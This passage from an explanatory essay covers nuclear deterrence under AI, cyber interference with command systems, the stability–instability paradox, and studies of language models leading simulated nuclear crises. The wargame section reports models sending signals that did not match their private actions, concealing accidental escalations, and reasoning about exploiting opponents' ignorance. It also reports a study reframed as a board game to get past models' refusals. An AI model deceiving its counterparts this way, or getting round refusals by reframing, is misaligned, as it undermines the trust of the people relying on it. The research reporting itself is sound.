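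Delegation also gives a deceiver more people to try to fool. If ten commanders can each order a launch, and in a crisis each has an independent 0.5% chance of believing a forged attack or a forged order, the chance that at least one believes it is about 5%. Making them wait for confirmed nuclear explosions, as Perimeter did, would reduce this danger because explosions are much harder to fake than a radar track.

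### When only one side knows

Gartzke and Lindsay are most concerned about interference that the victim never notices. They argue that nuclear weapons deter partly because states can show them off. The Soviet Union paraded its missiles through Red Square and let American satellites photograph its bases. It lost little by doing this, since knowing about a missile does not make it easy to stop. Because each side could see what the other could do, both broadly agreed on what a war would bring.

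Attacks on computer networks depend on secrecy. Stuxnet, the malware that damaged Iran's nuclear enrichment equipment, took years and hundreds of millions of dollars to develop, and within weeks of its discovery defenders patched the weaknesses it used. A state that has broken into its rival's nuclear command system would therefore lose its advantage by revealing it. Gartzke and Lindsay call this the cyber commitment problem.

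The dispute over the island shows why this is dangerous. Each side would lose 10 by backing down alone and 1,000 in a nuclear war. Suppose Northland has secretly disabled Southland's launch communications and would now lose only 5 in a war. Standing firm is now better for Northland whatever Southland does. Southland's AI reasons correctly from the evidence it has, but it still estimates that Northland would lose 1,000 in a war and puts the chance that Northland will stand firm below 1%. Southland therefore stands firm too, and they go to war.

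Both sides would have preferred Southland to know the truth, because Southland would have backed down and lost only 10, and Northland would have won the island without fighting. But Northland could not prove its advantage without giving Southland a chance to repair the damage. Southland might become suspicious if Northland acted unusually confident, but if suspicion alone made Southland back down, Northland could bluff without having broken into anything.

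Gartzke and Lindsay set out how the result of a crisis depends on what the target knows:

| What the target believes | If its command system is intact | If the rival has compromised it |
|---|---|---|
| It detects no interference | Deterrence holds | War, because only the attacker knows that the balance has changed |
| It detects interference it cannot repair | The rival can bluff, or the target may fire before it loses its weapons | The rival can coerce it, or the target may fire before it loses its weapons |
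| It believes it has repaired the damage | Suspicion and hostility grow | Suspicion and hostility grow |

Better detection would move Southland out of the cell that leads to war, but it would not necessarily make Southland safe. A state that finds malware it cannot remove may decide to fire while some of its missiles still work. Other writers have concentrated on this danger, but Gartzke and Lindsay reply that learning about a weakness can also persuade a state to compromise, and they consider hidden interference worse.

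They think the most dangerous pairing is a strong state and a weak one, such as the United States and North Korea. The stronger state has the skill to break into the weaker one's systems and a good reason to do so, since disabling a small arsenal could save its own cities if deterrence failed. But doing this secretly makes deterrence more likely to fail, because the weaker state will take risks in the belief that its weapons work. An ally that relies on a compromised arsenal might also act more boldly than it would if it knew the truth.

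Their argument relies on reasoning about incentives, because governments keep both nuclear command systems and cyberattacks secret. They describe the added risk as small but worth worrying about, given what a nuclear war would do. *A Game Theoretic Model of Thermonuclear Cyberwar*, a paper from the Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, turned the idea into a formal game based on Chicken, as a first step towards fuller models. In a later essay, Lindsay (2019) emphasised that gaining covert control of a nuclear command system would be extraordinarily hard, but warned that attempts could still cause confusion and "rational miscalculation".

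### The defender's advantage

A deceiver has to fool every independent source of evidence, because the defender needs only one accurate source to detect the deception. A real missile gives off heat, reflects radar and follows a path that physics largely determines. Visible preparations might also precede a large attack. If Southland has five independent ways of checking whether a launch is real, and Northland has a 10% chance of fooling each one, Northland has only a 1 in 100,000 chance of fooling all five.

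AI could make this checking faster and more thorough. Long suggests combining infrared and radar data with records of past launches and intelligence about a rival's readiness or patrols. He thinks the risk of a false alarm from AI is "likely modest" compared with that from the existing semi-automated system. Agahi adds that AI could detect when unusual readings come from a faulty sensor. In 2024 the defence company Northrop Grumman was developing software for the US Space Force that uses an object's speed, shape and altitude to rule out false missile tracks. The Pentagon has since announced plans for technology to find connections across satellite, radar and intelligence data that human analysts might miss.

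Dumbacher would use AI for simpler tasks and for cybersecurity but keep it out of nuclear warning, because she thinks the risk of invented or forged information outweighs the benefits. Long's case is stronger for accidental errors, where AI only has to improve on systems that have failed before. Dumbacher's caution is more persuasive when an opponent chooses the inputs, because good performance on ordinary false alarms is weak evidence of good performance on carefully designed ones.

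Southland could also lose its advantage if all five checks pass through one network or one AI model interprets them all. Northland may then need to succeed only once, which would raise its chance of deceiving the system from 1 in 100,000 to perhaps 10%. Southland could keep most of the benefit by giving AI four of the sources and leaving the fifth to a separate crew with its own equipment and line to the president. That would be slower, and the AI might be right more often than the crew, but Northland could not fool both in the same way.

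A faked missile attack also works only against a state that has to decide how to respond within half an hour. The false evidence has to stay consistent as more sensors come into range, and after half an hour the state can see that no missiles have landed.

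## Would very secure deterrence encourage smaller conflicts?

A state whose weapons would survive a first strike can wait out a false alarm and has less to fear from a surprise attack. But if two rivals are both this secure and each is confident the other will not start an all-out war, either may feel freer to seize an island or arm rebels against the other. Strategists call this the stability–instability paradox.

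The British strategist B. H. Liddell Hart wrote in 1954 that the hydrogen bomb made limited war more likely to the extent that it made full-scale war less likely (quoted in Arms Control Wonk's *The Stability-Instability Paradox*, 2010). The political scientist Glenn Snyder gave the best-known version of this idea in 1965. He reported the common view that a more stable nuclear balance makes peace less stable at lower levels of violence, then added that "one could argue precisely the opposite". Jervis stated the paradox more firmly in 1984. But according to Bailo and Goldsmith's *No paradox here?* (2021), he ultimately doubted that it would cause more wars, because a challenger could not be sure of keeping a small war under control.

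### Safer disputes, and more of them

Suppose any challenge to a rival carries a 1% risk of all-out war, in which the challenger would lose 1,000 units of value. The expected loss is 10, so a rational state challenges its rival only over prizes worth more than 10. If better warning systems and more reliable command cut the risk to 0.1%, the expected loss falls to 1, and it also becomes rational to challenge over prizes worth between 1 and 10.

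Each dispute is now ten times safer, but there may be many more of them. The total danger depends on how many prizes are worth between 1 and 10:

| Challenges in ten years | Risk of all-out war in each | Chance of at least one all-out war |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1% | 4.9% |
| 20 | 0.1% | 2.0% |
| 50 | 0.1% | 4.9% |
| 100 | 0.1% | 9.5% |

The risk of all-out war falls unless the number of challenges rises at least tenfold. But small conflicts also do damage. If each one does 2 units of damage to lives and property, the total expected damage is 60 for five challenges at the higher risk (5 × 12) and also 60 for 20 challenges at the lower risk (20 × 3). A fourfold rise in challenges would therefore cancel the benefit, even though all-out war would be less likely.

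The draft paper *Nuclear Stability and Conventional Conflict* (Kroenig and Trager, 2015) derives the paradox from a model of two rational states. Each can start a conventional war, and if either does, both must decide whether to launch a nuclear first strike. If one side would gain by striking first, both know that a conventional war would turn nuclear, so neither starts one. Secure second-strike forces remove the fear of nuclear escalation, so a dissatisfied state may start a conventional war.

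The result depends on the assumptions. Kroenig and Trager point out that in some other models a nuclear advantage makes its owner more aggressive, so an unstable balance leads to more conflict. In others, the danger of nuclear war stops a strong state from using its full strength, which encourages weaker states to challenge it.

### What the statistics show

Rauchhaus (2009), in *Evaluating the Nuclear Peace Hypothesis*, compared pairs of countries with and without nuclear weapons. He found, as the paradox predicts, that the odds of war dropped steeply when both countries had them, but that such pairs took more risks in less intense disputes.

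The political scientists Mark Bell and Nicholas Miller repeated Rauchhaus's analysis in *Questioning the Effect of Nuclear Weapons on Conflict* (2015) and reached a different result. In a summary for a London School of Economics blog (2013), they say that a computational error had led Rauchhaus to overestimate the deterrent effect of nuclear weapons by a factor of several million. After correcting the method, they found that pairs of nuclear states were not significantly less likely to fight wars than pairs without nuclear weapons. Pairs of nuclear states were also no more likely to fight at low levels, once Bell and Miller accounted for how often the two countries had clashed before both had nuclear weapons.

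That second adjustment matters because countries that build nuclear weapons often already have dangerous enemies. Suppose two hostile neighbours clashed in four years out of ten both before and after they got nuclear weapons. Comparing them with an average pair of countries, which almost never clash, would make it look as if the weapons had made them violent, even though they clashed just as often before.

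Bailo and Goldsmith think that both studies used the wrong comparison, because they included every pair of countries in the world. Pairs like Tanzania and Turkey are of little use for estimating what India and Pakistan would have done without nuclear weapons. Including allies is also a problem, since nobody expects nuclear weapons to make Britain and France fight. In Bailo and Goldsmith's data, 25 of the 44 nuclear pairs had no conflict.

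They instead built an artificial comparison for each of three rivalries. For India and Pakistan, they combined the records of other hostile pairs, mainly Egypt and Israel (57%) and Greece and Turkey (32%), weighted to best match the level of conflict between India and Pakistan before 1990. They then checked whether India and Pakistan had more conflict than the combined record after both had nuclear weapons.

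| Rivals | Both nuclear from | Conflict afterwards, compared with the artificial pair |
|---|---|---|
| India and Pakistan | 1990 | Clearly higher |
| China and India | 1988 | About the same |
| North Korea and the United States | 2006 | Lower |

Only one rivalry fits the paradox, and it is the one that drew scholars' interest after the Cold War. The North Korean result is weak because the data cover only four years after 2006. The American–Soviet rivalry has too little history before nuclear weapons for this method, but Bailo and Goldsmith see no clear extra jump in conflict after the Soviet Union got the bomb. Arms Control Wonk notes that the worst crises of the Cold War came in its first 15 years or so, when the nuclear balance was less secure than it later became.

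All of these studies measure the effect of both sides having nuclear weapons, but the paradox is about how secure those weapons are. Kroenig and Trager tested this directly. They studied only pairs of nuclear states between 1950 and 1992, and called a pair stable if each could reliably deliver nuclear weapons to the other's homeland. Moving from an unstable to a stable balance was associated with a 950% increase in the probability of a military dispute, after they allowed for other causes. This is the strongest result in favour of the paradox, but it comes from only 46 disputes, some of which were just threats or shows of force. Their standard of security is also low, since a force that can reach a rival's capital may not survive a first strike.

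The results may also be mixed because of which conflicts the studies counted. Atwell and Logan (2026), in *Shadow Wars in the Shadow of the Bomb*, argue that earlier studies overlooked indirect conflict, in which rivals avoid fighting each other openly. When they included it, they found that pairs of nuclear states were significantly more likely to engage in it. If they are right, secure deterrence may change how rivals fight more than how often they fight each other directly.

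### Kargil and May 2025

In early 1999, less than a year after India and Pakistan had both tested nuclear weapons, Pakistani troops crossed the Line of Control that divides Kashmir. They advanced 8 to 12 kilometres along a 150-kilometre front and occupied mountain positions near Kargil. India drove them back without crossing the line or widening the war, and Pakistan withdrew in July. More than 1,000 people died in the fighting.

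Kapur (2005), in *India and Pakistan's Unstable Peace*, argues that Kargil, which many scholars cite as an example of the paradox, shows nearly the opposite. In Cold War Europe, the West feared an attack by the Soviet Union, which had the stronger army and could hope to win a conventional war if nuclear war was very unlikely. In South Asia, Pakistan wanted to change the border but was the weaker state. India had about twice as many combat aircraft and 1.7 times as many tanks, so a purely conventional war would have been disastrous for Pakistan. In Kapur's view, Pakistan attacked because the risk of nuclear escalation made India afraid to start a full-scale war.

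Suppose, with invented numbers, that India would lose 20 by leaving Pakistani troops in place, and that a full invasion of Pakistan would carry a 10% risk of a nuclear war in which India would lose 1,000. The invasion has an expected loss of 100, so India keeps the war small. If the risk were only 0.1%, the expected loss would be 1 and India would invade. If Pakistan foresaw this, it would keep its troops on its own side of the line. The limited attack still has to be fairly safe, and Kapur accepts that Pakistan relied on it not leading immediately to nuclear war.

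Kapur's evidence includes interviews with Pakistani officials and with the former prime minister Benazir Bhutto, who said that senior army officers believed India "could not resort to conventional war". Responding to a later article by Kapur, Bailo and Goldsmith object that people can believe nuclear weapons deter India without being emboldened by them. They add that Bhutto was out of power during the Kargil war. They also note that India's army chief attributed the country's restraint to a wish for international support, while other scholars think fear of nuclear escalation mattered more. The available evidence probably cannot settle the disagreement.

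Pakistan's leaders also expected foreign governments to support them, which Kapur attributes to little more than wishful thinking. Instead, Pakistan was isolated, lost hundreds of soldiers and gained no territory. A perfectly rational adviser might have told its leaders not to try, whichever explanation of their confidence is right.

After Kargil, some Indian leaders became less afraid of escalation. One senior officer told Kapur that many policymakers had concluded Pakistan "will not use nuclear weapons until it is half gone". India acted much more boldly in May 2025 than it had in 1999. After gunmen killed 26 people in Indian-controlled Kashmir, India blamed Pakistan, which denied involvement. On 7 May India struck targets in Pakistan itself as well as in Pakistani-controlled Kashmir. The two countries exchanged missile and drone attacks until they agreed to a ceasefire on 10 May.

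The May fighting fits the paradox if both governments thought nuclear war unlikely and so felt able to strike. It also fits Kapur's account if each side stopped early because it feared what a longer war might lead to. His account explains less well why India was willing to hit Pakistan proper, unless India had come to see the nuclear danger as smaller. Four days of fighting is weak evidence for either explanation unless we know what the leaders believed.

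### Pressing up to the line

Superintelligent systems that prevented accidents and kept small wars under control would remove Jervis's reason for doubting the paradox. A strong state that wanted more territory would have less to fear from launching a limited attack. By Kapur's reasoning, a weak state would have more to fear from launching one, because its stronger rival could hit back without risking nuclear war. These systems could therefore encourage limited attacks by some strong states and discourage them by some weak ones.

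Better prediction would also tempt states to start smaller conflicts, because they would know more precisely how much they could take without provoking a nuclear war. Suppose Southland has 100 border districts and would give up as many as 30 before starting a nuclear war. If Northland knows this limit exactly, it can take 30 districts and stop. If the limit applies separately to each crisis, Northland can later take 30 more. Southland's limit may also be very high, because a rational state would accept large losses before starting a war in which it would lose far more. Rational rivals have reason to settle without fighting, so Southland might hand over the districts, but it would still lose them.

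Now suppose Northland thinks the limit on how many districts Southland will give up is equally likely to be any number from 0 to 99. Taking one district gains 1 but carries a 1% risk of losing 1,000, so Northland takes none. This uncertainty protects Southland less as Northland's forecasts improve. If Northland learns that the limit is between 25 and 34, it can safely take 25.

A vague limit would therefore do little to deter a superintelligent rival unless the outcome really were left to chance, as with Schelling's roulette wheel. The United States did something similar in Europe during the Cold War. According to Kapur, it stationed troops and short-range nuclear weapons where a Soviet invasion would automatically involve them, to make a conventional war more likely to become nuclear.

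Real uncertainty is dangerous even if Northland is deterred, because a lost patrol or a malfunctioning drone might still cross the border by accident. If each such accident carried a 1% risk of nuclear war, 20 of them would carry a total risk of about 18%.

A fixed limit of zero would be even more dangerous, because a single stray patrol could start a nuclear war. Kroenig and Trager's model has a second possible outcome, in which nobody starts a conventional war because both sides expect any attack to lead to nuclear strikes. They set it aside because nuclear powers have fought many small conflicts, but AI systems able to make binding commitments might bring about this outcome.

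### Exact punishment

Southland could instead promise an exact and limited punishment. Suppose each district is worth 1 to Northland, and Southland does 1.2 in damage for each one Northland takes. Northland then loses 0.2 per district, whether it takes one or 50, so there is no threshold below which taking districts is profitable. Accurate prediction now helps Southland, because Northland can foresee that Southland will carry out the punishment. A stray patrol leads to a small loss instead of a risk of nuclear war.

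The threat is also easier to believe than a threat of nuclear retaliation, because after a small attack Southland still has a reputation worth protecting.

But Southland needs enough conventional strength to carry out the punishment, and a much weaker state may not have it. Schram's formal model in *Conflicts that Leave Something to Chance* suggests that the risk of nuclear escalation may require larger conventional forces.

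The two sides also have to agree on what counts as punishment. If Northland regards Southland's response as a new attack and answers it at the same rate, they enter the spiral described earlier. A rate below 1 would prevent that, but would leave Northland with a net gain on every district. Southland could avoid this dilemma if both sides accepted a rule against retaliating for a fair punishment. Perfect reasoners would see the advantage of such a rule, but could still disagree about who attacked first.

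Exact punishment seems harder for a rational challenger to exploit than a vague limit when the attack is open and Southland can match it. Vague limits may still be useful against attacks too large for Southland to answer in kind, as long as the uncertainty is real.

Hidden attacks are harder to deter with either policy. Irregular Warfare Initiative's *The Wars Nuclear Weapons Don't Prevent*, a podcast episode based on Atwell and Logan's article, lists proxy war, military help for other countries' forces, covert action and cyber operations as ways for nuclear powers to compete without fighting directly. Some of these are hard to trace. If Southland can identify the attacker only half the time, a punishment of 1.2 becomes an expected punishment of 0.6, and Northland gains 0.4 on average from each attack. Southland would have to raise the punishment above 2 to deter Northland, and punishing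 the wrong country by mistake would then do more harm.

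## How do present AI systems behave in simulated crises?

Researchers cannot observe superintelligent rivals, so they put existing AI systems in charge of imaginary countries and record what they do. Most of these experiments use large language models, which learn from human writing, including books on nuclear strategy. The models are far from perfectly rational, but their choices can show whether some familiar dangers, such as deceptive signals and unexplained accidents, also arise when machines make the decisions.

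### The first wargames

In 2022 researchers at Meta combined a language model with strategic planning and reached human-level play at Diplomacy, a board game of alliances and betrayals. Kenneth Payne, a professor at King's College London, notes in *AI Arms and Influence* (2026) that such programs negotiated impressively but were also prone to deceive. In 2025 he and Baptiste Alloui-Cros had language models play the prisoner's dilemma, in which each player gains by betraying the other but both do better if they cooperate than if they betray each other. Over nearly 32,000 decisions, Google's Gemini exploited cooperative opponents, while OpenAI's models stayed cooperative even when this badly hurt their results.

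*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) describes an early experiment on simulated conflict that Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues ran in 2024. They asked five models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, to make military or foreign-policy decisions for a nation in situations that included cyberattacks and invasions, and another model worked out the consequences. The models chose peaceful actions more often than violent ones, but all five escalated at first, sometimes suddenly, and most occasionally chose extreme violence or nuclear weapons. A 2025 study found similar results with 12 later models.

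Max Lamparth and colleagues compared language models with national security experts in a 2024 wargame about a crisis between the United States and China. The game had no nuclear options. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) summarises the main result: the models could be more aggressive than the experts, and changes to the scenario altered their choices. Developers have since replaced the models in both 2024 studies several times, so the results are now mostly of historical interest.

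### Twenty-one nuclear crises

In February 2026 Payne published a much more detailed experiment with OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash. Each model played six games against each of the others and one against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. The models led two invented superpowers, loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. One had better nuclear forces and the other had a larger army.

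On each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's next move, and chose a public signal and a private action, which did not have to match. Both sides acted at the same time. Payne scored the 30 available actions from −95 for complete surrender to 1,000 for a nuclear attack on the enemy's capital and cities. All-out conventional war scored 100, hinting at nuclear use 125, a single tactical nuclear strike 450, and a threat to destroy cities 850. The models received descriptions of the actions but not the scores.

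Payne also added accidents. Whenever a model chose an action scored at 125 or above, the simulation had a 5–15% chance of replacing it with an action up to three steps higher. Only the side that had the accident knew it was unintended.

Nine games had no deadline except a limit of 40 turns. The other 12 had deadlines of 12 to 20 turns. Most of these ended when one side gained a decisive lead, often well before the deadline. If neither side did, the one holding more territory at the deadline won. The table's win counts exclude the three games between copies of the same model.

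| Model | Wins without a deadline | Wins with a deadline | Games in which it reached 450 or above | Games in which it reached 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 | 86% | None |
| GPT-5.2 | 0 of 4 | 6 of 8 | 64% | 14%, both times by accident |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1 of 4 | 3 of 8 | 79% | 7%, by choice |

GPT-5.2 changed the most when games had a deadline. Without one, the median of its highest action in each game was 175, which meant moving tactical nuclear weapons forward. With a deadline, the median was 900, which falls between a threat to destroy cities and a final warning. In one game, the two sides competed for mineral deposits, and whoever held more territory after turn 15 would get them all. GPT-5.2 was behind on the last turn. It reasoned that nuclear use was extremely dangerous but that "the alternative is certain strategic defeat", launched a limited nuclear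 strike and won.

Payne suspects that GPT-5.2's earlier caution came from its training. Developers commonly have people rate a model's answers and then reward the kinds of answer the raters prefer, which may have taught GPT-5.2 to avoid aggression unless the pressure was very great. He says he cannot prove this from outside OpenAI. Even under pressure, GPT-5.2 kept some caution and never chose all-out nuclear war (1,000). In the two games where it reached that level, it had chosen 725 and 950, and accidents raised them to 1,000.

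The effect of the deadline itself is harder to establish. If GPT-5.2's six wins had fallen at random among its 12 games against other models, it would have lost all four games without a deadline about 3% of the time. This suggests that the deadline mattered, but the games with and without deadlines also used different stories. In one deadline story, failing to strike first meant certain destruction, and in another, defeat would end the nation's independence. Payne acknowledges that he cannot fully separate the effects of the deadlines from those of the stories. The best evidence for the deadline's effect comes from the mineral race, where nobody's survival was at stake. GPT-5.2 peaked between 450 and 725 in its two games there, and never went above 450 in any game without a deadline.

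### Signals and accidents

When little was at stake, with actions scored below 200, Claude's signals matched what it did 84% of the time. When it chose actions scored between 200 and 500, 70% were more aggressive than it had announced, and above 500, 60% were. A rational deceiver might behave this way, earning trust when it gives up little by being honest and using that trust when a surprise is worth more. Opponents could see Claude's record but did not adapt to it.

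Gemini's signals matched its actions only half the time. It wrote in its private reasoning that "my reputation for unpredictability is a tool, not just a trait." Payne's instructions had described one of the two leaders as unpredictable, which partly explains Gemini's behavior. But all three models played that leader at times, and Gemini treated unpredictability as a strategy on 29% of its turns, compared with 14% for Claude and none for GPT-5.2. Gemini won the fewest games, and human leaders have also usually gained little from seeming mad.

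Two copies of Claude found each other highly credible and finished their game in seven turns. Payne writes that they reached nuclear use by turn 4 and concludes that credible threats can speed up a conflict. By "nuclear use" he may mean only nuclear signalling, because he gives turn 6 as the figure for two copies of GPT-5.2, which never went beyond signalling in all 40 turns of their game. One copy of Claude did choose multiple tactical strikes on turn 5. But the copies of GPT-5.2 also found each other credible and stayed at a standstill, so credibility alone does not explain the speed of Claude's game.

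Accidents happened in 18 of the 21 games. The instructions prompted the models to consider telling their opponents about an accident, but no model ever said that an escalation had been unintended. Claude and GPT-5.2 both wrote privately about exploiting the opponent's ignorance. Models that faced an accidental escalation took it as evidence that their opponent was aggressive or unreliable. Jervis found that human leaders tend to read a rival's behaviour the same way.

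Admitting that the attack was an accident might not have helped much, since a model that had attacked on purpose could have said the same thing. The silence is still worrying. AI rivals could exchange thousands of messages before a missile landed, but the messages would clear up a misunderstanding only if the rivals were willing to explain themselves.

### Did nuclear threats fail?

Payne examined how opponents responded to 268 actions scored at 125 or above. They de-escalated after 25% of these actions, and after 18% of those scored at 450 or above. In a narrower count in his appendix, opponents de-escalated after 4 of 28 actions at that higher level, or 14%. King's College London's *Shall we play a game?* gives 25% as the rate after tactical nuclear use, but Payne's figure also covers mere signalling.

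These rates do not show that deterrence failed. Payne measured how often a nuclear threat or strike made an opponent retreat from a fight already under way, which is usually harder than deterring an attack. If the risk of retaliation deterred a model from attacking, the rates would not include that success. The narrower count also leaves out nuclear strikes that ended the game, because the opponent had no later turn in which to respond.

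The models could also make concessions in eight ways, from a symbolic gesture to complete surrender, but they never did, even when they were losing. Losing models did sometimes reduce the violence. The mildest action any model took was to return all forces to where they had started, which made up 6.9% of choices.

### What the 95% figure counts

Many reports of the study led with the figure of 95%. Tom's Hardware's *AI chatbots used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of AI war games* explained it as at least one tactical nuclear detonation in 20 of the 21 games. King's College London's own announcement of the study, *Artificial intelligence under nuclear pressure*, also reports tactical nuclear use in 95% of games. The paper gives 95% both as the share of games in which both sides made nuclear signals and as the share in which at least one side used tactical weapons.

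The second figure is compatible with the lower rates for individual models, which range from 64% to 86%. If each side had a 76% chance of using nuclear weapons, roughly the average for the three models, and the two sides decided independently, at least one would use them in about 94% of games (1 − 0.24²).

But the figure may slightly overstate how often nuclear weapons were used. Payne counts any action scored at 450 or above as crossing the threshold for tactical use, but two of those actions, scored at 850 and 950, are threats, so a game could count without a nuclear explosion. He mentions three occasions when a state apparently made such a threat before anyone had used a nuclear weapon.

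The 95% is also a share of games, not of decisions. Of the about 650 choices the models made, only 28 were at 450 or above and came before a game's final turn, although strikes on the final turn would add to that number. A model that uses a nuclear weapon once in a 20-turn game has behaved very dangerously, but it has held back on the other 19 turns.

The forum post *Strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident* reports results in which all-out nuclear war happened twice by accident and once by choice. The title describes those results accurately, but its ratio is based on only three events.

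### The reward for escalating

In Payne's game, the side that chose the more escalatory action gained territory, and a larger gap between the two sides' actions brought a larger gain. A side that got five points ahead won immediately. Nuclear strikes reduced both sides' forces, but civilian deaths carried no penalty. A state could win by launching an all-out nuclear attack, unless its opponent launched one on the same turn. Threats against cities gained much less territory until one side had used a nuclear weapon.

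The rules of Payne's game are very different from those of the earlier island dispute, where even a 1% chance of nuclear war was enough to make a perfectly rational state back down. In this game, a perfectly rational player whose only goal was to win might use nuclear weapons earlier and more often than GPT-5.2 did. Concessions usually moved a player closer to defeat and brought nothing in return, so it is less surprising that no player made any.

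The models had to infer some of this from the results of earlier turns, and the stories also pushed them toward the same conclusion. One story included a warning that allies would defect if the leader looked weak. Another included a statement that "all options must be considered" if the alternative was national annihilation.

Payne answers that the three models would have behaved alike if the stories had determined the outcome. They behaved differently, and two copies of GPT-5.2 held back for 40 turns in a game that rewarded escalation. The differences between the models are therefore more informative than the overall rate of nuclear use, which depends heavily on the rules.

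### Advice without a score

Jensen and colleagues, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies and Scale AI, tested models without an opponent or a score. They wrote 151 scenarios and asked eight American and Chinese models to recommend an action from a short list. They produced 9,514 versions of the scenarios by changing the country that needed advice and adding sentences. Each model answered every version five times, giving about 380,000 answers in total.

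In the 76 scenarios about escalation, a model could recommend not escalating, threatening or using conventional force, or threatening or using nuclear force. The share of answers that recommended a nuclear threat or strike ranged from 8% for ERNIE to 23% for GLM, both Chinese models. Almost all of these were threats. Each model recommended using nuclear weapons in less than 2% of its answers, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 never did.

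The models often gave different answers to the same prompt. All five runs agreed on only 43% of escalation prompts, ranging from 25% for DeepSeek to 72% for Gemini. On 24% of prompts, the same model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. The settings allowed some randomness, and the order of the options changed each time, but neither should affect a perfect reasoner's answer unless it considered two options equally good or had a reason to be unpredictable. An official who asked such a model once would not know whether asking again would produce the opposite advice.

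Consistency did not make a model safe, however. Gemini, the most consistent model in the escalation scenarios, recommended no escalation more often than any other model (58% of answers), but it also recommended nuclear use most often (1.9%).

Models also recommended a nuclear threat or strike more often when they advised North Korea (31% of answers) than when they advised the United States (10%). Some of this difference may be sensible, since a weak state may depend more on nuclear threats. Telling models that the state's survival was in danger and suggesting a strategic nuclear strike to them raised GPT-5.2's rate by 4.2 percentage points and DeepSeek's by 8.3. Five of the eight models showed no significant change.

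The short lists of options probably account for some of the models' apparent hostility to arms control. In scenarios about arms control, where a model could only cooperate or refuse, GLM and Gemini refused about 70% of the time. When Jensen and colleagues repeated a sample of questions with "None of the above" added, models chose it in 14 of the 24 arms-control answers, and all 14 proposed cooperating under certain conditions. The study also has no human answers for comparison, so it cannot show whether experts would have recommended nuclear threats more or less often.

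### Thinking in Japanese

In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (Touchent, 2026), nine models advised a country in the last round of a contest over a resource. Only their country had nuclear weapons, and launching them would destroy the opponent and win the contest at once, with no possibility of retaliation. The instructions did not mention morality or civilians. Touchent gave the models the same prompt in English, Japanese, French and Portuguese, and ran each version 30 times. The table shows how often three of the models recommended a launch.

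| Model | Losing badly: English / Japanese | Even: English / Japanese | Winning easily: English / Japanese |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 97% / 90% | 93% / 17% | 40% / 0% |
| Gemini Pro 3.1 | 100% / 100% | 100% / 100% | 53% / 13% |
| GPT-5.2 | 100% / 100% | 100% / 93% | 100% / 97% |

Touchent tested whether the language of the question or the language of the reasoning mattered more by giving Claude Sonnet the English prompt for the easily winning side and telling it which language to think in. Sonnet launched 93% of the time when told to think in English and 37% when told to think in Japanese. It had launched 40% of the time without a language instruction, so adding the instruction to think in English more than doubled the rate.

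Touchent suggests that Japanese writing associates nuclear weapons more closely with their victims. When Claude thought in Japanese, it often raised moral concerns about a strike unprompted. In the 30 original English runs for the side that was winning easily, Claude launched in 1 of the 13 answers that used moral words and 11 of the 17 that did not. The moral words may not have caused the restraint, since Claude could have been explaining a choice it was already going to make.

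The facts and the strategic problem were the same in every language, so a perfect reasoner with fixed goals would have made the same choice each time. Either Claude reasoned badly in at least one language, or its goals changed with the language.

Touchent presented the problem as a move in an academic board game because several models refused to answer direct questions about launching a nuclear attack. The launch rates therefore do not measure how a model would respond to an official who asked about a real war.

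All three studies included GPT-5.2, so comparing its results can show how much the set-up matters. The figures are only roughly comparable because the first two rows count games and the last two count answers.

| Study | Situation | How often GPT-5.2 chose nuclear use |
|---|---|---|
| Payne | Game without a deadline | 17% of games |
| Payne | Game with a deadline | 100% of games |
| Jensen and colleagues | Advice to a named country, with no score | Under 2% of answers |
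| Touchent | A strike that wins and cannot be answered | 93–100% of answers |

The same model can appear pacifist or dangerous to the world depending on the test. Much of the variation follows the incentives in each test. GPT-5.2 used nuclear weapons most often where doing so brought victory and carried the smallest penalty.

### Attack or wait

In *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (2026), Maxim Chupilkin, a political scientist at Oxford, used a simpler game that didn't mention nuclear weapons. In each period, two players chose at the same time whether to attack or do nothing, and the game ended as soon as either attacked. A player did best by attacking while the other did nothing, second best if neither attacked, third best if both attacked, and worst by doing nothing while the other attacked. Chupilkin ran each version of the game 80 times with GPT-5, GPT-5 Mini and versions of Claude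 Sonnet and Gemini.

| Version | Games that ended in war |
|---|---|
| Two players who did not know how long the game would last | 65% |
| The same, with three players | 81.3% |
| Two players who knew there would be exactly ten periods | 100% |
| Two players of unknown length who could send public messages | 42.5% |

The high rate of war in the first version may have been rational. Like Fearon's gunslingers, players who were attacked had no later period in which to retaliate. Chupilkin also told them only how the outcomes ranked, so they could not know whether a surprise attack was slightly or much better than peace.

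If both players know that period ten is the last, both should attack then, because there is no future peace to protect. Each can foresee this in period nine and has no reason to wait, and the same argument applies back to period one. By this backward induction, perfect reasoners who expected each other to follow the same logic would attack immediately. The models always ended up at war, but they stayed at peace for an average of 1.7 periods first.

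Messages reduced the number of wars even though promises weren't binding. A player planning a surprise attack could also promise peace, so a perfect reasoner might give such messages little weight. Current models may therefore cooperate more easily than perfect reasoners would. They may also be easier to exploit, as Claude's opponents were in Payne's games.

### Students and newer models

*LLMs as Strategic Actors* (Solopova, Skorik and colleagues, 2026) compared six models with groups of business students in the United States. The students had taken part in four simulations, on the Middle East, Taiwan, the Arctic and a wildfire, and the models received the same briefings and lists of actions. The models chose the same action as the students between 25% and 54% of the time in the first round, and between 16% and 33% in the second.

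Each decision offered three to six options, so a model choosing at random would have matched the students' choices between 17% and 33% of the time. By the second round, the models predicted the students' choices hardly better than chance. This is evidence against replacing human wargames with simulated ones, although different students might also have disagreed with one another.

The models' stated reasons were mostly about stability, coordination and lower risk, with little about defeating an adversary. These reasons were far less ruthless than the private reasoning in Payne's games. But the models and students both chose more severe actions in the second round, so cooperative language did not guarantee restraint. In *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (Drinkall, 2025), three older models also accepted more harm to civilians in the later turns of 90 simulated conflicts.

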